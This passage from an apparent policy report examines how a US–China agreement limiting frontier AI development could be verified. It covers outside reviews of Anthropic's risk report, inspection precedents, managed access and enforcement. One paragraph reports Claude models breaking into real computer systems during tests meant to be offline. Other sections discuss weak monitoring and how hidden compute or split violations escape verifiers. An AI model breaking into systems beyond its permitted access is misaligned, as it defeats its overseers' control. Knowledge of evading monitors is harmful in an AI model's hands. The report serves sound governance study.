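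In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

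Access to one internal document changed outside reviewers' judgement of Anthropic's monitoring. The document included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could help other developers. For this assessment it could redact anything that was not already public, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. METR could still publish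 its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which is the kind of disagreement a verifier would want to hear about.

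The redactions would be a serious problem under a treaty. An American reader who trusts METR may accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence, but a Chinese official would have to rely on an American non-profit's account of evidence that an American company had redacted. Embedded evaluators can therefore help a government supervise its own companies, but a rival government would probably want its own inspectors.

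Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the reviewers find them. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting records for METR in August, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

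Anthropic then searched 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. If six evaluators divided the flagged records and spent a minute on each, they would need almost 13 years of full-time work. Human inspectors at a large company will therefore depend heavily on AI to choose what they read. They need a way to test whether it misses violations, such as planting a few known ones.

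### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

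The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

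Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what they were allowed to disclose. Both accounts point to the need for written rules on what employees may tell evaluators. Without such rules, cautious employees will say little, and the company may treat an honest answer as a leak. American nuclear regulations forbid plant owners to punish employees for giving information to the regulator. An AI treaty would need similar protection that also covers conversations with foreign inspectors, which companies and governments might otherwise treat as espionage.

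### Precedents for on-site inspection

AI Frontiers compares whole-lab inspection to American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads by hand. Those inspectors saw much less than AI inspectors would under the article's proposal. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived near a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same near a plant in Utah.

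American inspectors at Votkinsk stood at the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they did not enter the production halls. Because the factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, they could also X-ray the containers. Watching the gates works for missiles, which have to leave by road or rail, but someone can leave an AI company with a new training method memorized. Under later treaties, inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles, but the host country could cover each warhead to hide its design.

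The IAEA has dealt with commercial secrets too, since owners of uranium enrichment plants closely guard their centrifuge designs. In the early 1980s, several countries agreed on a system that lets inspectors enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. Inspectors look for changes in the pipework that could allow production of weapons-grade uranium. They can do this without seeing inside a centrifuge, but few AI violations are as easy to see from the outside.

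Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are a closer match for embedded evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had them at every plant since 1978, and Scher cites them as a precedent for full-time auditors inside AI companies. The commission limits how long inspectors can stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Inspectors can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were working there.

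No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in almost three decades, which is a warning against relying on emergency powers. A government that requests one makes a public accusation, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. After so long without a request, the first would probably seem even more hostile. The treaty also allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. In that time, 100,000 H100s could do about fifteen training runs at the draft agreement's cap, or the owner could erase the evidence. Routine inspections are more likely to take place because they require no accusation.

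### Would inspectors steal secrets?

The main objection to whole-lab inspection is that it would let in a rival's spies. An AI Frontiers article argues that inspectors would make little difference because a determined state can steal the secrets anyway. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide channels. A foreign government could also bribe or coerce employees, exploit weaknesses in software or hide spyware in equipment before delivery.

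Inspectors, like a slow outgoing link, could leak ideas much more easily than weights. An inspector who could photograph 5 kilobytes of data on each screen would need 200 million photographs to copy a 1 TB model, but one photograph, or a good memory, is enough to take away the main idea of a new training method.

Inspectors would also learn things that thieves often cannot. Someone who steals a million files has to work out which ones matter, but an inspector can ask the researcher who wrote the code why it works and which alternatives failed. The answers could save a rival months of experiments.

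Companies evidently think they still have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic would have had little reason to redact METR's evidence if its competitors already knew what was in it. The remaining American lead over China also suggests that some secrets haven't leaked, although better access to chips explains part of that lead. American companies therefore probably have more to lose from mutual inspection than Chinese companies do.

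Inspectors' accounts and laptops would give hackers another way into AI companies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that works with several companies is an especially attractive target, because one successful attack could expose secrets from all of them.

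### Managed access

Arms control has a compromise called managed access, in which the host may hide some things as long as inspectors can still check compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Logging off the computers would make an AI inspection pointless, so an AI treaty would need different rules.

Inspectors could read records on the company's own machines in a guarded room, without phones or any way to copy files. They might first see only a project's purpose, chip use and test results, and ask for code or data if something seemed inconsistent. Only a few named inspectors would see the most sensitive material, and the treaty could bar them from AI development for several years afterwards. METR already uses six confidentiality levels, and restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers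 directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. These rules work because METR wants to keep the secrets, but a government's inspectors might have orders to pass them on. Technical methods that reveal only whether a record passes a check would therefore be safer where they work.

Anything a company is allowed to hide from inspectors could also conceal a violation. If inspectors get random access to what is hidden, raising their chance of finding a violation also exposes more of the company's legitimate secrets. Suppose a company may hide ten of its projects, and inspectors may uncover two of the ten at random each month. If one project is forbidden, they have a 93 per cent chance of uncovering it within a year. But each legitimate project is equally likely to be uncovered, so after a year the inspectors will probably have seen about nine of the ten.

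A reviewer that both governments trusted could avoid this by examining all ten projects and reporting only whether each broke the rule. The reviewer could be a team from a third country or an AI system in a sealed facility. The team would need enough expertise to recognise forbidden research, but most people with that expertise work for the companies under inspection or their competitors.

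## Combining the methods in a US–China agreement

Every verification method has gaps, so a US–China agreement would have to combine methods with different gaps. For example, a reviewer trusted by both governments could examine every project a company declared and still not know about a data centre on a military base.

### Four questions and six layers

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions and group the methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could be enough on its own to answer all four questions. The table merges some of these layers.

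| Question | Security features in chips | Taps, sensors and tracking | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as declared? | Chips sign a record of what they loaded | Trusted computers repeat a sample | Staff say whether the records are genuine |
| Did the work obey the rule? | Chips run an agreed test on the model | Separate trusted chips run the test | Staff explain what the work was for |
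| Did declared chips do any other work? | Chips log everything they run | Traffic or power readings don't match the records | Staff mention unrecorded jobs |
| Are there undeclared chips? | Chips refuse to run without approval | Inspectors follow chips from factory to scrapyard | Informants and spies report hidden sites |

A rational cheater will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect. Suppose a verifier would catch 90 per cent of false records and 90 per cent of hidden work on declared chips, but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. The cheater would build a hidden data centre, so the agreement's detection probability would be 30 per cent, and better network taps would not raise it. A cheater could also split a violation between declared and hidden sites so that each part is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest countering this by designing each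 check to detect violations half the size of those the rule forbids.

The layers also make one another harder to evade. Someone who wants to defeat a chip's security features needs people to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, and any of them might talk. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals. Even weak methods can help in this way. An owner who puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites has to hire one of the few companies that can build there, which adds more people who might talk.

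Programmes that rely on people could start first. Taps and sensors would take longer, because a precise system might need one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. These devices also have a margin of error, and as algorithms improve, a country could build more capable AI each year with the same amount of undetected compute. Baker and colleagues therefore think the devices suit the early years of an agreement.

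*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and describes them as complementary. Inspectors and audits fit most naturally under oversight, repeated computations and cryptographic proofs under proof, and secure chips, taps and meters under infrastructure.

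In practice, these methods have to be combined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Proof that a record of a computing job is accurate does not show why someone ran the job. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and they want research on them that both countries can trust.

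### The evidence that three rules need

The next table compares a 10²⁴ FLOP cap on training, a 60-day wait before a new model is used to help with AI research, and a full pause. It assumes a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, which provide 6 million chip-days in 60 days. The last column shows how many randomly chosen records inspectors would have to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding the example violation, if all records cover equal amounts of chip time.

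| Rule | Main evidence | Example of a violation | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Chip register, training records, repeated computations | One run at the cap (29,000 chip-days) | 620 |
| 60-day wait | Date of the last change to the weights, every job the model did, the purpose of each job | 640 copies of the model working on 16 chips throughout (960 chip-days) | 19,000 |
| Full pause | Power readings, code reviews, interviews, search for hidden projects | One experiment of 10²¹ FLOP (29 chip-days) | 620,000 |

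The cap is the easiest to verify because breaking it takes the most computing, and because the number of operations is harder to dispute than their purpose. War on the Rocks also considers monitoring training compute the most straightforward limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would prefer international approval of a developer's case that its model is safe, but uses compute thresholds instead because it considers AI safety too underdeveloped to discuss that goal precisely.

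To verify the waiting period, inspectors would need to find the right record and then recognise capabilities research in it. A domestic evaluator with wide access to one company might be able to do this. A rival government would find it much harder, and 60 days leaves little time for follow-up questions.

A pause is in one respect simpler to verify than a cap. If all training is forbidden, a sensor that detects training is enough to raise an alarm, and the verifier doesn't have to add up operations. But if the pause also covers research, sampling cannot find the small experiments. A verifier could reasonably ignore a single small experiment and concentrate on large runs, where verifying a pause takes about the same evidence as verifying a cap.

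All of these rules are vulnerable to undeclared chips. A thousand hidden H100s can exceed the cap in 29 days, and even a few could run a copy of a model that its owner had promised not to use.

### Building the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues say their draft agreement could start with confidence-building and transparency, then add restrictions as political support grows. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections. The table shows a possible sequence along these lines, with published estimates of how long the technology would take.

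| Stage | Measures | Time needed | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Lists of chips and sites, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | About a year for the chip checks | A shared estimate of each side's computing |
| Inspections | Serial-number checks, visits at short notice, inspectors inside companies | Little new technology, but both governments must agree on access | A cap on large declared runs |
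| Installed devices | Power meters, taps, gateways, a centre for repeating computations | One to two years, or "a few years" | Finer limits on what declared chips do |
| Secure chips | Hardware that both sides have examined | Several years, with replacement of old chips | Fewer inspections |

The estimate of about a year for chip checks comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which examines ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking, and the same methods could later serve an international agreement. Declarations would still need outside checks. According to the United Nations brief, AI developers' self-reports do not replace external verification.

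The two governments could begin with subjects their experts already agree on. The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) calls these "low-hanging fruit" in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* and gives two examples: a channel for reporting AI incidents and measures to keep terrorists from using AI. Neither limits AI development, but an incident channel would give officials practice in asking each other uncomfortable questions.

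Delay also makes the chips harder to trace, because their number roughly doubles every nine months. Governments would therefore benefit from starting the chip register even before they agree on a limit.

### Time to notice and time to respond

Detection is useful only if the other parties can still act on it. The condition is

time to notice + time to settle the evidence + time to respond < time to gain a decisive lead.

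Published estimates say more about how fast a rival could advance than about how fast anyone could notice or respond.

| Interval | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company catches up if only the United States pauses | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| Another country catches up if only the United States and China pause | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
| American companies' lead over China | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei |
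| A secret project completes one frontier run | 6 months with 10,000 H100s, under 2 days with a million | Calculated from estimates of hidden chips |
| A verifier notices a secret project | No measured estimate | Parshall sets a target of two years |
| Other parties respond | No estimate | Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection |

A country that cheated with a single secret training run might catch up or get a better model without gaining a decisive, lasting lead. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

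In a hypothetical example, a secret project with 44,000 H100s needs three frontier runs of six weeks each, with two months of research after each of the first two. It would gain its lead after about eight months. If the verifier has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the project each month, it has an 83 per cent chance of noticing within eight months. But if the other parties need three months to settle the evidence and respond, the verifier must notice within five months, and the chance falls to 67 per cent. If they need six months, it falls to 36 per cent, and the verifier would need a monthly chance of 43 per cent to bring it back to 67. Preparing a response in advance could therefore help as much as doubling the monthly chance of detection.

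A state could also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Everyone would notice at once, but with a million working H100s, the state could finish a frontier run before other governments agreed on sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the parties destroyed existing AI chips and dismantled the supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the use of today's models. Removing the fast links between racks would be less drastic, and the owner would still have to refit the data centre before training.

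### Who would judge disputed evidence

The draft puts the agreement under an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. The council could admit other powerful states, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. A small council can change the rules quickly, but with only two members, a country accused of breaking them would help decide its own case.

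An AI agreement could not survive an argument about one data centre that lasted as long as the six-year dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large radar in Siberia, at a site where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Although the two countries already had a joint commission for compliance questions, the Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

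A third party might be a more credible judge. Baker and colleagues think inspected states would more easily trust it not to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence. One compromise is a national verification office that employs citizens of third countries as interviewers. Another possible model is the IAEA, which judges compliance and can refer cases to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. The two governments also disagree about how far the United Nations should oversee AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

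International inspectors already work in China. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes how the IAEA inspects Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside two national bodies, both within ministries led by the Communist Party. These bodies are not independent, but the arrangement has allowed technical checks. The precedent is modest because a civil reactor is much less sensitive than a leading AI company.

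Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate, apply a more intrusive check to one site, demand that the owner temporarily switch off the suspected chips, or impose part of a penalty. In a serious case, the temporary shutdown should come early, because 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's cap, while the parties argued for 30 days. An honest owner would lose a month's income from the chips, so the agreement might need to compensate owners found innocent.

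The parties would also have to work out who was responsible for a violation. A company might have cheated without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have deceived a cloud provider. Baker and colleagues would require providers and governments to report violations on their chips or territory. Prompt reporting would suggest that the provider or government was not involved, and a failure to report would count against it. The agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

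Once the parties had established a serious violation, they could respond with sanctions, tighter export controls or the loss of shared benefits. At the extreme, they could use cyberattacks or military force against the data centres. They could also stop complying themselves, which is the easiest threat to carry out but would restart the race with the violator already ahead. Some proposed chips could enforce the rules by shutting down. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, because a government that could shut down its rival's computers without anyone else's approval could use that power as a weapon.

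### States outside the agreement and companies that write the rules

An agreement between the United States and China would not cover computing power in other countries. These countries have about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 8 million H100-equivalents, if Epoch AI's shares for recent growth hold for the whole stock. Some of them could develop frontier models themselves, and any of them could rent chips to a party that wanted to cheat.

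Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state. The two countries would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would sanction states that these offers failed to persuade. States that stayed out would also face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and interference with their projects if they worked towards superintelligence. These measures would work best while few countries can make advanced chips.

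Smaller states could reasonably object that two powers had made the rules for everyone. A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would let current owners keep models trained with far more compute, while forbidding newcomers from training equivalents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused resentment for a similar reason, because it has divided its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states since 1970. Yuyuan Tantian describes the AI safety community as elite and centred on the West, with too few Chinese participants and little discussion of the Global South.

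Companies could also gain from writing the rules. Leicht, in the interview with Leicht and Singer, says that to slow development, the industry would first have to agree on a standard, which the government would then turn into law. Trump has shown no interest in this, and Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time. Letting companies write the standard would use the knowledge of the people who build the models, but the companies could choose thresholds that suited them and burdened smaller competitors. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, objects that American institutions write most of the standards for judging American companies' products. When a model is certified as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether anyone besides the developer assessed it. If the Chinese government accepted such certificates, it would be relying on American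 companies both to write the standard and to judge whether their own models met it.

The two countries describe the danger in different terms. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and Yuyuan Tantian reports that the two sides mean different things by "major risk". Americans ask whether AI could destroy human society, while the Chinese side worries more about concrete harm in everyday use. A limit expressed in FLOP or serial numbers would at least mean the same thing in both languages, even if the governments had different reasons for accepting it.

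### Positions on whether it could work

Supporters of immediate inspection think governments already have the tools they need. AI Frontiers argues this for whole-lab inspection, and Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could change that. The claim is most convincing for large runs at declared sites, where inspectors can compare chips, records and staff accounts, and least convincing for secret projects, which inspectors cannot visit until someone finds them.

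Others think the technology needs several more years. In 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They thought rules on AI development in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. The effort up to that point had been small. Baker and colleagues list grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of verification devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Together, these amounts are less than 1 per cent of the cost of one data centre with 100,000 chips.

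These two groups disagree partly because they assume different rules and margins of error. A government that only wants to know whether a rival is openly running huge training jobs could begin with inspectors, but one that fears a hidden project of 10,000 chips would want much better technology, and even that might not satisfy it.

Amodei argues that a partial speed limit is realistic but a pause is not. One argument for a partial limit is that it makes cheating less rewarding than a pause does. If full-speed development adds 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a developer who cheated by continuing at full speed would gain 14 points a year on rivals who had paused, but only 7 on rivals who had slowed to half speed, so the verifier would have twice as long to notice before the lead reached a given size. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict at what point models become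 dangerous, so a limit that still allows progress may let developers pass that point. They want a halt that could last decades, but they admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in 2025 to accept one.

Sceptics doubt that any version of the agreement would survive the US–China rivalry. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the United States might pause, said he did not know, because China might carry on. Kimmel, a former diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or failed over unrelated disputes. He notes that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An American demand to count China's chips would look to Beijing much like such a blockade.

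Commercial pressure could have the same effect within one country. Leicht warns that if one major developer refused to slow down, the risk would remain almost as high, and that the president might use competition law against companies that coordinated. Koopmanschap and Barten write that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would require only shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, not trust. US–Soviet arms control supports this view, since distrust led the two sides to inspect each other's missiles. But each side could count the other's missiles fairly well before it signed, and neither the US nor China can yet count the other's AI chips that well.

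Some researchers therefore propose that the two countries cooperate without agreeing on a common limit. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they should cooperate in practical ways while competing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country strengthens its own safety work and the two share selected information about new threats and how to reduce them. This approach would need little verification because neither side would promise to slow down. It could make models safer and help officials get to know one another, but neither country would have any assurance about how fast the other was developing AI.
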